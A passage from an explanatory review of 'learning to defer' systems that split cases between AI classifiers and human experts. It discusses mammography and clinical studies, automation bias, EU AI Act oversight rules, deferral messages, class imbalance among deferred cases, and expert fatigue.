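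The study closest to learning to defer is *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system called CoDoC. CoDoC takes the confidence score from an existing diagnostic model and learns at which scores the model tends to be more accurate than clinicians. It uses the model's diagnosis at those scores and defers the other cases to clinicians. On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, it cut false positives by 25% compared with double reading, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

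In the CoDoC study, no clinician read the retained cases, and for the deferred cases the researchers used decisions that clinicians had already made without seeing CoDoC's output, so clinicians had no opportunity to over-rely on it. This setup matches the formal definition of deferral, but it means the results can't show how radiologists would behave if a hospital installed the system and displayed its scores.

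### Treating the absence of a flag as proof of safety

Under strict deferral, experts never see the cases the machine keeps, so those cases can't make them complacent. The risk arises when the software marks parts of an image or displays a low score, because the radiologist may then pay less attention to everything left unmarked. This may be why the NHS readers tested by Taib and colleagues found fewer of the cancers the software missed when they read with AI than without it.

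*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar effect with three radiologists and 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with AI scores and marks. Individual readings changed from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious only six times. Of the 168 changes to normal, 111 were for healthy women and 57 for women with cancer.

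After the consensus discussions, sensitivity was 81% without AI and 75% with it. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, which meant 71 fewer false alarms. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists' errors became more like the AI's when they used it. They made more correct decisions overall with AI but missed 23 more cancers, so whether the trade-off was beneficial depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. As in the NHS experiment, the session without AI always came first, so the order may have contributed to these differences.

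Diagnostic Imaging (2026) concludes from Taib and colleagues' experiment that radiologists should search just as thoroughly when the software flags nothing. Software makers could also lower the threshold for marking a region, so that fewer cancers go unmarked. But this produces more marks, and AuntMinnie reports that median reading time in the experiment rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

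A low score does not reliably rule out cancer. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the Transpara version used in MASAI, in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Many interval cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, so even a perfect reader would have missed them.

The absence of a flag could also mislead doctors outside radiology. A family doctor who receives a "normal" report may stop investigating a patient's cough, whether a radiologist or a machine decided the case. Strict deferral does not prevent this, because the machine's decisions on the cases it keeps still reach other doctors. The mammography experiments tested only the people who read the images, so they don't show how a family doctor would react.

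### What European law requires

Banerjee and colleagues invoke a requirement for human oversight. In the European Union, this requirement is in Article 14 of the AI Act, under which developers must design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Article 14 requires that the overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, given that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when they received flawed advice.

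These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Mammography software would normally belong to the second group.

Whether a pure deferral system could comply is open to interpretation. The argument against it is that people cannot reverse an output "in any particular situation" if they never see it. For example, a radiologist who never learns that the machine cleared a scan has no chance to disagree.

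Article 14 of the EU AI Act arguably allows some outputs to go unreviewed, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system but does not explicitly require them to review every output. The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features: two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule would be largely redundant if all high-risk systems needed a check on every case.

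The more permissive reading seems more plausible, but it would still require hospital staff to be able to look up any retained case and overturn the decision, monitor error rates and switch the system off. A deferral system that allowed none of this would probably not comply, even if its decisions were very accurate. National rules can also be stricter; the UK, for example, requires a human signatory.

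### Whether oversight rules work

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies can therefore do harm, by making faulty algorithms appear safe and by letting agencies and software companies shift the blame to the person who was supposed to be checking. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

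His criticism applies most clearly to signing off. A rule requiring a radiologist to approve every mammogram the software had cleared would formally satisfy a demand for human involvement, and a radiologist who missed a cancer would take the blame. The case of the Epic Sepsis Model also supports his criticism. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out how often it failed across a whole hospital.

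But the screening studies show that people can sometimes oversee a machine well. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected about half of the alerts and found 20 cancers among the mammograms tagged as normal. They were specialists, they had the same images as the software, and they formed their own opinions before seeing an alert. Green wrote about government decisions, where officials often lack such advantages. The screening evidence therefore supports testing each form of oversight where people will use it, which Green also wants, rather than abandoning oversight by individuals.

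With deferral, at least nobody pretends that a person has checked the retained cases. A hospital can use the time it saves to check the system as a whole. Radiologists could, for example, read a random sample of retained scans, mixed unlabelled among the deferred ones so that they don't know what the machine decided. In breast screening this would be slow to reveal missed cancers, because radiologists in PRAIM found only one or two cancers in every 10,000 mammograms tagged as normal. Matching all the retained cases against a cancer registry would find more missed cancers, but only after the women had received a diagnosis.

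## The expert without help on the deferred cases

Experts who never see the machine's output can't over-rely on it, but they can't learn anything from it either. Banerjee and colleagues also criticize deferral on this point, writing that dividing up the cases leaves the expert "entirely unassisted" on the ones the machine defers. The argument is that these cases are typically the hardest, and that deferral keeps the expert from seeing information the machine has that would help. The expert therefore makes mistakes that some help could have prevented.

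The complaint that the expert gets no help on the deferred cases compares deferral with a system that does give help. Without the machine, the radiologist in the example would read all 1,000 scans unaided, including the 250 deferred ones. Deferral leaves more time for each of those 250. It could still do harm if the mix of deferred cases changes the radiologist's accuracy, as *Too Much of the Same* suggests. Otherwise, the complaint is about a missed opportunity to help the radiologist with those scans.

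### Hard for the machine or hard for the expert

A blurred scan may be hard for everyone. A rare disease may be hard for a machine trained on few examples of it but easy for a specialist. The machine may easily detect a faint pattern, spread across the whole image, that the specialist cannot see.

Confidence rules, which ignore the expert's accuracy, and learned rules, which take it into account, treat these cases differently. The table assumes a confidence threshold of 80% and no charge for deferring:

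| Kind of case | Machine right | Expert right | Confidence rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only for the machine | 60% | 95% | defers | defers |
| Hard only for the expert | 95% | 60% | retains | retains |
| Hard for both, expert better | 60% | 65% | defers | defers |
| Hard for both, machine better | 60% | 55% | defers | retains |
| Easy for both, expert better | 95% | 97% | retains | defers |

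Deferred cases are therefore the hardest for the machine only under a confidence rule. Neither rule selects cases based on how hard they are for the expert. A learned rule even defers some easy cases, because the expert is slightly better at them.

Hard cases for machines and for people overlap. In the example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist is right on 92% of the retained scans and 77% of the deferred ones. But the overlap is partial. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for groups of cases that are indistinguishable to a class of models, meaning that no model in the class can identify who in the group is ill. A physician who can must be using information or a way of reasoning that those models lack.

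Suppose half the patients in such a group are ill and a physician diagnoses 80% of the group correctly. A model that can only give every patient a 50% chance of illness has an average squared error of 0.25. Basing the prediction on the physician's answer reduces the error to 0.16. In a test on X-rays of partly or fully collapsed lungs, Alur and colleagues found that human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, even though physicians were no better than the algorithms on average. They could also identify this group of patients in advance.

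They also found that human judgement added a lot on cases where several models gave the same answer. A rule that defers only when the model's confidence is low might never send those cases to a physician.

### Whether deferral has to withhold information

Mozannar and colleagues treat the human as a fixed predictor, whose answers do not depend on what the classifier outputs.

The training method doesn't require the expert to decide without help. The loss needs only the expert's decision on each training case, and developers could collect those decisions from experts who had seen the machine's output. The deferral rule would then learn when an assisted expert does better than the machine. Developers would have to freeze the classifier first, as in post-hoc training, because otherwise the output the experts saw would become outdated. They would also have to pay for new decisions, since most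 existing records come from experts who worked alone.

Withholding the machine's opinion is therefore a convention, which products such as ChestLink already break.

### What the machine knows about the cases it defers

If the machine defers a case because its prediction is uncertain, showing that prediction to the expert may not help much. With two possible labels, a prediction with a calibrated probability of 50% is right as often as a coin toss, and one with 55% is right only slightly more often.

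In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested how much it helps to show people the AI's prediction on deferred cases. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a probability for each statement. Under one policy, the system decided the statements on which the AI was confident and passed the rest to people along with the AI's probability. Another policy divided the statements similarly but didn't show people the probability. The first policy was the best in theory, but its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the second's.

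The participants gave too much weight to their own evidence and too little to the AI's. But this explains little of the result, because even perfect weighting would have improved their accuracy only slightly. The best policy was already nearly as accurate as an ideal classifier that combined the AI's probabilities with people's own assessments.

When people had to decide every statement themselves, seeing the AI's probabilities improved their accuracy significantly. The probabilities helped mainly on statements where the AI was confident, which a deferral system does not pass to people. *Why not both?* (2023) similarly reports that people benefited from a model's assistance mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident, and a confidence rule never defers such cases.

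These results seriously weaken the criticism of confidence rules, at least for laypeople checking facts. They weaken it less for learned rules, which can defer a case on which the machine is fairly accurate because the expert is more accurate still. In such a case, the machine's prediction is still useful to the expert.

### When showing the machine's answer pays

For example, the machine is right on 75% of the 200 subtle scans and the radiologist on 82%, so a learned rule defers them all. Suppose the radiologist feels sure about 100 of these scans and is right on 96, and feels unsure about the other 100 and is right on 68. The machine is right on 75 in each half. The deferral rule cannot tell the halves apart, because only the radiologist knows which scans are in which half.

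| What the radiologist does | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the machine | 96 | 68 | 82% |
| Follows it only when unsure | 96 | 75 | 85.5% |
| Follows it when unsure and in a third of the sure cases | 89 | 75 | 82% |
| Always follows it | 75 | 75 | 75% |

Following the machine on the unsure scans gains 7 correct answers, but following it on all the sure scans would lose 21. The gain therefore disappears if the radiologist also follows the machine on a third (7/21) of the sure scans. If the radiologist follows it on more than a third, showing the machine's answer reduces the total number of correct answers.

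To get the general rule, write u for the share of cases on which the expert is unsure, and e_u and e_s for the expert's accuracy when unsure and when sure. The machine's accuracy is m. The expert takes the machine's answer in a fraction f of the unsure cases and q of the sure ones. Showing the answer changes accuracy by

u × f × (m − e_u) − (1 − u) × q × (e_s − m)

which is positive only if

q / f < u × (m − e_u) / ((1 − u) × (e_s − m))

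For the subtle scans, the right-hand side is (0.5 × 0.07) / (0.5 × 0.21) = 1/3, so the radiologist must follow the machine more than three times as often when unsure as when sure. A radiologist who follows it half the time when unsure can follow it no more than a sixth of the time when sure.

The calculation assumes that within each half, the radiologist follows the machine without regard to whether it is right. A radiologist who uses the machine's answer as a prompt to look again, and changes their mind only when they see something new, would do better. The calculation also treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad.

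The most important assumption is probably that the machine is equally accurate in both halves. If it is right on 80% of the scans the radiologist is sure about and 70% of the others, its overall accuracy is still 75%. But the radiologist now gains only 2 correct answers by following it when unsure, and would lose 16 by following it on all the sure scans, so the threshold falls from a third to an eighth.

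The possible gain depends on the radiologist having information that the deferral rule lacks. If the rule could identify the scans the radiologist would be unsure about, it would keep them for the machine, which is better at them. The system would then reach 85.5% without showing anyone a suggestion. It would also reach 85.5% if the radiologist could send the scans they were unsure about back for the machine to decide.

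### Four messages about camera-trap images

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when people see the machine's answer on deferred cases. People had to say whether an animal was present in photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such images contain no animal, because wind or heat set off the camera. When an animal is present, it can be difficult to spot if it is distant or camouflaged.

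Bondi and colleagues' system gave each image a score and deferred it if the score fell between two cut-offs. They used human labels to choose cut-offs that would make people and machine together as accurate as possible while deferring only about 1% of images. In a test set of about 150,000 images, the system deferred 1,297. The machine was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

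The researchers recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person judged 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers selected the images so that exactly half of the machine's predictions were right.

| Message with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The machine deferred | 61.9% |
| The machine's prediction | about 56% |
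| Both | about 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they were told that the machine had deferred but not what it had predicted. The researchers think the deferral message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took.

The images were clearly hard for people too. On the data the researchers used to set up the system, an individual volunteer's label was right 96.1% of the time. Different people labelled that data, but this can hardly explain the whole drop to 58.4%.

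### Why wrong predictions did more harm

Compared with seeing no message, seeing only the machine's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on images the machine got right. It lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on images the machine got wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Bondi and colleagues explain this asymmetry by noting that people and the machine tended to fail on the same images. Without a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images that the machine got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore fix only about a third of people's answers, while a wrong prediction could overturn the half that were right.

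The figures suggest that when people disagreed with a prediction, they weren't much more willing to follow it if it was wrong than if it was right. The 5.1-point gain is 15% of the wrong answers that correct predictions could have fixed, and the 8.7-point loss is 17% of the right answers that wrong predictions could have overturned.

Shared errors limit how much a machine can help, but they don't make its help harmful on average. Suppose people give way in a fixed share s of disagreements, e is their accuracy alone and m is the machine's. The gains and losses then add up to a change in accuracy of

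s × (m − e)

The overlap between people's errors and the machine's does not appear in this formula, because it reduces the gains and the losses by the same amount. In this experiment, people were right on 58.4% of the images and the machine on 50%, so if the machine influenced people indiscriminately, their accuracy was bound to fall.

The size of the loss therefore depends partly on which images the researchers chose. With the effects they measured, showing the prediction lowers accuracy by 1.8 points when the machine is right on half the images. If it were right on 57.7%, as it was on the full set of deferred images, the loss would be about 0.7 points, and at about 63% there would be no loss.

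### How far the result applies

Before the test, participants practised on ten examples, and the machine was right on nine. This gave them some reason to expect good advice, so following the machine may have been reasonable even though it was right half the time in the test, as in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues.

The participants also did not know that the system had deferred every image. Only some images came with a deferral message, so a prediction without one could have looked like a confident prediction. Accuracy fell below chance only when participants saw a prediction without the message. In a working deferral system, experts know that every case they receive was deferred, so the more relevant comparison is between people who saw only the deferral message and people who also saw the prediction. Adding the prediction lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

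Most participants were laypeople. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti images took the same survey. Both did better when they knew that the machine had deferred, but they responded somewhat differently to the combinations of messages. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

### Later tests

The closest follow-up with professionals is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 US clinicians written cases, based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to treat each patient. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A random half of the clinicians saw all the AI's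 predictions. For the other half, the system hid predictions that were likely to mislead and showed the message "the model defers to you".

The results below cover only diagnoses on which the AI was mostly wrong:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy of treatment | Failed to treat a condition that was present | Treated a condition that was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
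| The deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions avoided the extra needless treatments, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. Accuracy also fell from 62% to 55%, but only the rise in untreated conditions was statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may have contributed to these differences.

The deferral message improved accuracy in the camera-trap experiment but did not improve the clinicians' accuracy. One difference is that a camera-trap image needs only one answer, so a person who saw the deferral message without a prediction had no other AI output to consider. But the clinicians could see "heart failure: likely" beside a deferral on pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the visible diagnoses may have come to mind more easily, or that clinicians may have taken the deferral to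 mean that the patient did not have the condition. Every clinician in the deferral group had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this.

This experiment cannot show how much useful information deferral withholds, because only about a tenth of the hidden predictions were right. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would not have those diagnoses, and if it could otherwise identify yes-or-no predictions that were 90% likely to be wrong, it would reverse them instead of hiding them.

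The best evidence that help can work on deferred cases comes from a small pilot by Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. They agree that deferral isolates the expert, but they propose keeping deferral and adding help. In the pilot, a language model classified reports of spinal scans by whether they described a particular narrowing of the spine. The 30 cases where its predictions were least certain, about 5% of the test set, went to 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds who did not specialise in spinal disorders.

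The participants answered first. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its main reason for and against the diagnosis, its conclusion and a probability, and could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with this help than the model did alone. Whether they changed their answers also depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply accepting its conclusions.

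This result is more encouraging than the camera-trap result, but the designs differ in several ways. In this study, participants recorded a provisional judgement, saw reasons as well as an answer, and could check those reasons against the text. No group took a second look without help, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering. The participants also lacked the specialist knowledge of the doctors who would receive such cases in a hospital, so they probably had more to gain from help.

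### Why help and over-reliance are hard to separate

Under strict deferral, nobody reviews the cases the machine retains, so the two criticisms of learning to defer, over-reliance and lack of help for the expert, can apply only to the deferred cases. Showing the expert the machine's answer on those cases provides help but creates a risk of over-reliance, and hiding it removes both.

Learned rules make the conflict sharper because they defer cases on which the expert is more accurate than the machine, so m − e is negative. An expert who gives way to the machine equally often on every kind of deferred case will therefore lose accuracy. On the subtle scans, giving way in one disagreement in six would lower accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points. Confidence rules can defer cases on which the machine is more accurate than the expert. Even indiscriminate reliance helps on those cases, but they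 should not have been deferred.

Machine help on cases that a learned rule defers therefore improves decisions only if experts rely on it selectively. There is some evidence that people do. The veterinary radiologists tested by Fogliato and colleagues relied on AI output shown early mainly for difficult findings. In the camera-trap experiment, seeing the prediction raised agreement with the machine by 11.6 percentage points when people were unsure of their answer and by 4.5 points when they were confident.

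That may not be selective enough. If the radiologist and the machine make errors independently on the subtle scans, they disagree on 41 of the 100 unsure scans and 27 of the 100 sure ones. At the break-even point, the radiologist follows the machine on all of the unsure scans and a third of the sure ones, which raises agreement by 41 points on the unsure scans and 9 points on the sure ones. The first increase is more than four times the second, compared with only about two and a half times in the camera-trap experiment.

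People also tend to misjudge how much evidence the machine's agreement provides. In an interview with MIT IDE, Alex Moehring, an economist who worked on the fact-checking experiment, said that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a radiologist and a machine misread the same shadow in the same way, the radiologist may take their agreement as independent confirmation. Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on information that the person is not already using, even if this makes the AI less accurate on its own.

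## Whether the expert's accuracy stays the same under deferral

A learned deferral rule relies on an estimate, written a(x) in the formulas above, of how often the expert is right on each kind of case. Developers make this estimate before they deploy the system. Deployment then changes which cases the expert sees, and how many. If this affects the expert's accuracy, the estimate is wrong as soon as the system is in use. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, note that research on deferral generally assumes that people decide equally well whether or not a machine chose their cases.

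### Recorded and simulated experts

The assumption that experts stay equally accurate under deferral enters with the training data. Developers need the expert's answers to all kinds of cases, including those the machine will later keep. They usually get these answers from labelling sessions in which people worked through an ordinary mix of cases with no machine involved. Few such records exist. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) knew of only two public datasets suitable for training a system with several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 online workers, who averaged 87 tweets each.

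Many researchers simulate the expert instead. FiFAR contains the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts on applications to open a bank account. These analysts are more lifelike than most simulated experts. An analyst's chance of error typically depends on about a dozen features of the application and on the machine's fraud score. Some analysts follow the score closely, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

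In FiFAR, each analyst's chance of error depends only on the case. An analyst is as likely to spot a given fraud after seeing 40 honest applications as after seeing 40 frauds, and the time of day makes no difference. A deferral method tested on FiFAR therefore can't do harm by changing how the analysts work.

Data from a deferral system already in use would show how experts decide under deferral, but only on the deferred cases. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of online fraud detection, where analysts might review only the hardest 5% of purchases. Those reviews provide little evidence of how well the analysts would do on the other 95%, some of which a new rule might start to defer. Leitão and colleagues also warn that people change their behaviour as they learn or revise their beliefs, which learning to defer doesn't model.

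The problem is worse if the experts also supply the correct labels. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) considers a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable training data. The employees who will receive the deferred applications also label the first ones. If deferral later shifts their answers and the company keeps training on them, the machine will learn the shifted answers as correct.

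### How the learned rule can go wrong

Suppose the expert's accuracy depends on the whole set of deferred cases, D, as well as on the case itself, and write it a(x, D). The expected number of right answers is then

Σ (retained cases) η(x) + Σ (deferred cases) a(x, D)

where η(x) is the machine's chance of being right. Moving one more case z from the machine to the expert changes the total by

[a(z, D + z) − η(z)] + Σ (x in D) [a(x, D + z) − a(x, D)]

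The first bracket is the expert's advantage on the case itself, which is the only term the ordinary rule uses. The sum that follows is the effect on all the other deferred cases, and it is zero only if the expert's accuracy is fixed.

In the example of 1,000 scans, deferring the 50 rare ones gains two right answers. But suppose the extra work lowers the radiologist's accuracy on the 200 subtle scans from 82% to 79%. That loses six, so the total falls from 911 to 907. Retraining on new decisions wouldn't correct the mistake, because the radiologist is still more accurate than the machine on both kinds of scan and the rule would keep deferring both.

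A larger effect could cancel the benefit of deferral. The system in the example gets 913 scans right, compared with 897 for the machine alone, and the 16 extra correct answers all come from the 250 deferred scans. If the radiologist's accuracy on those scans fell by 6.4 percentage points, the gain would disappear. The effect could also be positive, in which case the ordinary rule may defer too few cases.

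### Over-deferring a rare class

Deferral can change the proportion of each class among the cases the expert sees. *Too Much of the Same* tested this with three methods. Selective Prediction is a plain confidence rule. Compare Confidence weighs the classifier's confidence against a second model's estimate of human error. RealizableSurrogate is the loss proposed by Mozannar and colleagues.

In a task to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. At 90% coverage, RealizableSurrogate deferred 38.1% of the test images in that class, Compare Confidence deferred 46%, and Selective Prediction deferred 48.3%. A rule that ignored the class would have deferred about 10% of them.

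This isn't necessarily a fault, since the machine was trained on few scans of collapsed lungs and may well be worse at recognising them. The radiologist still sees mostly scans without a collapsed lung, though the mix is more even than it would be without deferral. If collapsed lungs are as rare among new scans as in the training data, 1,000 scans include about 32, and the 100 deferred scans contain 12 to 16 of those.

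The researchers produced much more lopsided sets of deferred cases by removing training examples of one class from three other datasets. Among deferred photographs of galaxies, that class's share rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with Compare Confidence. Among deferred tweets, it rose from about half to between 89.8% and 92.5%, depending on the method. The researchers describe changing only the training data, so the class was scarce in training but still common among the cases to decide. A hospital could face the same situation if it bought software trained on patients unlike its own, or if a disease became more common after training.

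### The same galaxies in three mixes

The researchers then tested whether a lopsided mix of classes affects people's decisions. They recruited 300 people through Prolific and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each person sorted 150 galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". RealizableSurrogate had deferred all the images, and participants knew an AI model had passed them on. One group saw equal numbers of each class, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth. All the images came from the same two pools of 135, so the groups differed in the mix of classes, not in the kind of galaxy.

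| Mix of images | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the others. People in both lopsided groups did significantly worse than the balanced group on their majority class. They did better on the minority class, although the gain for smooth galaxies was not statistically significant.

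The main effect of the mix was not significant either (p = 0.735), even though overall accuracy fell by nine or ten points. This is probably because the statistical model weights the two classes equally. With equal weights, the three groups score about 75%, 74% and 72%. People were therefore about as good at telling the galaxies apart in every group, but those with unbalanced lists made more of their errors on the more common class.

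In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, participants called only about 57% of the images smooth. Answering "smooth" every time would have been right for 90% of the images. Participants didn't know the proportions and never found out whether an answer was right, so they had little chance to discover this. The researchers suggest telling experts that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed.

### Opposite predictions about which class suffers

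Psychologists have described two effects that could arise here. The first is the test-taker's effect, the tendency to choose answers that fit one's expectations about the whole set of answers. A student who has just marked "B" four times in a row may doubt the fourth answer and change it, even though the questions are unrelated. This effect would lead to more errors on the majority class, as in the galaxy experiment.

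The prevalence effect predicts the reverse. When a target appears in at most about 10% of images, people miss it more often, apparently because they start to require stronger evidence before reporting it. According to *Too Much of the Same*, researchers have found this effect in laboratories, in simulated baggage screening with trained staff and in breast cancer screening.

The researchers looked for the test-taker's effect by checking how accurate participants were when they switched from one answer to the other. Switches were less accurate after longer runs of the same answer in the lopsided groups, but not in the balanced group. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and its support for the test-taker's effect inconclusive.

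The pattern could also appear if people ignored runs. When 90% of the images are smooth, a long run is usually a run of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ends it is to "non-smooth", and that answer is usually wrong. Short runs more often consist of "non-smooth" answers, and the switch back to "smooth" is nearly always right. If each answer depended only on the image in front of the person, with the accuracy rates in the table, switches would still be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and only 43% after a run of five. In the balanced group, the rate would hardly change with the length of the run.

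The low share of "smooth" answers is better evidence that people expected a more even mix. Another possible explanation is that small irregularities stand out more after a long series of smooth galaxies. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since accuracy didn't change significantly between the first, middle and last 50 images.

Radiologists may not respond as these participants did. They know roughly how common each disease is, and they search for a small abnormality instead of judging an object's general look. The prevalence effect therefore seems more relevant to them than the other effect, and deferral could weaken it. In the X-ray example, collapsed lungs appear in about 3% of all scans but in 12% to 16% of the deferred ones, so a radiologist might miss fewer of them. No experiment in *Too Much of the Same* tested this.

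### Why people did better on delegated cases

Hemmer and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result. They asked 196 people to sort deliberately distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as airplane, bear and boat. Their model delegated an image when it estimated that a person would be more confident than the classifier. Two groups received delegated images, but only one knew that a machine had chosen the images. A control group received images drawn at random from the whole test set.

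People who worked on delegated images were more accurate and more satisfied with the task than the control group. Human and machine together did better than either alone. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvements to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task.

This does not show that delegation made anybody better at recognising a given image. The control group had different images, and the model chose the delegated ones because people were likely to do well on them. Accuracy would be higher on the delegated set even if each person's accuracy on every image were fixed. People may also have felt more capable because their images were easier for them.

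The two results don't conflict, because the galaxy experiment kept the kind of image constant and changed the mix. A deferral rule can choose cases that suit people and still change how they answer those cases.

Comparing the two delegated groups is a better test of whether accuracy stays the same, because both received images from the same set. Hemmer and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between people who knew about the delegation and people who didn't. Knowing that a machine chose the cases therefore seems to matter little by itself, although a deferral message helped in the camera-trap experiment.

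Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, also found that combined performance improved when the AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI. This casts doubt on letting radiologists send back the scans they feel unsure about, which works only if they are good judges of their own uncertainty.

### Fatigue and drift

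An expert's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. Specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, which means many more false alarms. An estimate of a(x) that averages over the whole morning would be too low at the start and too high by the end.

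Deferral could reduce or increase the expert's fatigue. A radiologist who reads 250 scans instead of 1,000 should be less tired, but those 250 no longer include the easy scans that gave some rest.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make accuracy depend on the number of cases the expert has already received, ρ. Accuracy first rises as the expert warms up. It then falls according to

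base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(k(ρ − midpoint)))

where k sets how steep the fall is. One of their example curves has a peak of 100%, a base of 70% and k = 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, its midpoint is at 37.5 deferrals. The expert is right about 96% of the time after 20 deferrals, 85% after 38 and 73% after 60. If the machine is right on 80% of such cases, the expert has the advantage for roughly the first 44 deferrals.

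Each deferral brings the decline in the expert's accuracy closer, so the system has to plan ahead. It might handle a fairly easy case itself so that the expert is fresh for a harder one. Zhang and colleagues train the deferral rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program receives a reward for every right answer by the human-machine team and a penalty if the share of deferred cases leaves a set range. On four image datasets, their system, FALCON, was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage.

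All the experts in those tests were simulated, and their accuracy followed the kind of curve that FALCON was built to handle. The other methods assume that an expert's accuracy is constant, so FALCON had an advantage. The simulation also treats every deferred case as equally tiring, and the expert as equally accurate on easy and hard images at any given moment.

Mou and colleagues replace a(x) with a_t(x), the expert's accuracy at time t, without assuming a particular shape for how it changes. The best rule defers when a_t(x) is at least η(x). In this model, fatigue depends on the time and not on the workload, so a radiologist who received no scans all morning would be as tired at noon as one who received every scan. Because no deferral affects the expert's later accuracy, the system can still decide each case separately.

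Their method learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over time, and can also use a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it with simulated experts based on three online workers whose accuracy had fallen while they labelled photographs. One version raised the whole system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points compared with a rule that doesn't account for time.

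Mou and colleagues also replayed the 200 answers that each worker had given. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This is a better test than simulation alone, since real errors depend on the image as well as the time. But no machine had chosen which images the workers labelled, so the replay can't show how they would have responded to deferral. Mou and colleagues say the method needs validation with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use.

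Removing the record of recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the time alone provided most of the information the system needed. The record helped more when the simulated expert departed from the usual pattern, but it still added only 0.58 points for one worker whose accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor staff, and a hospital whose radiologists tire in a predictable way could probably do without them.

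### Loss of skill

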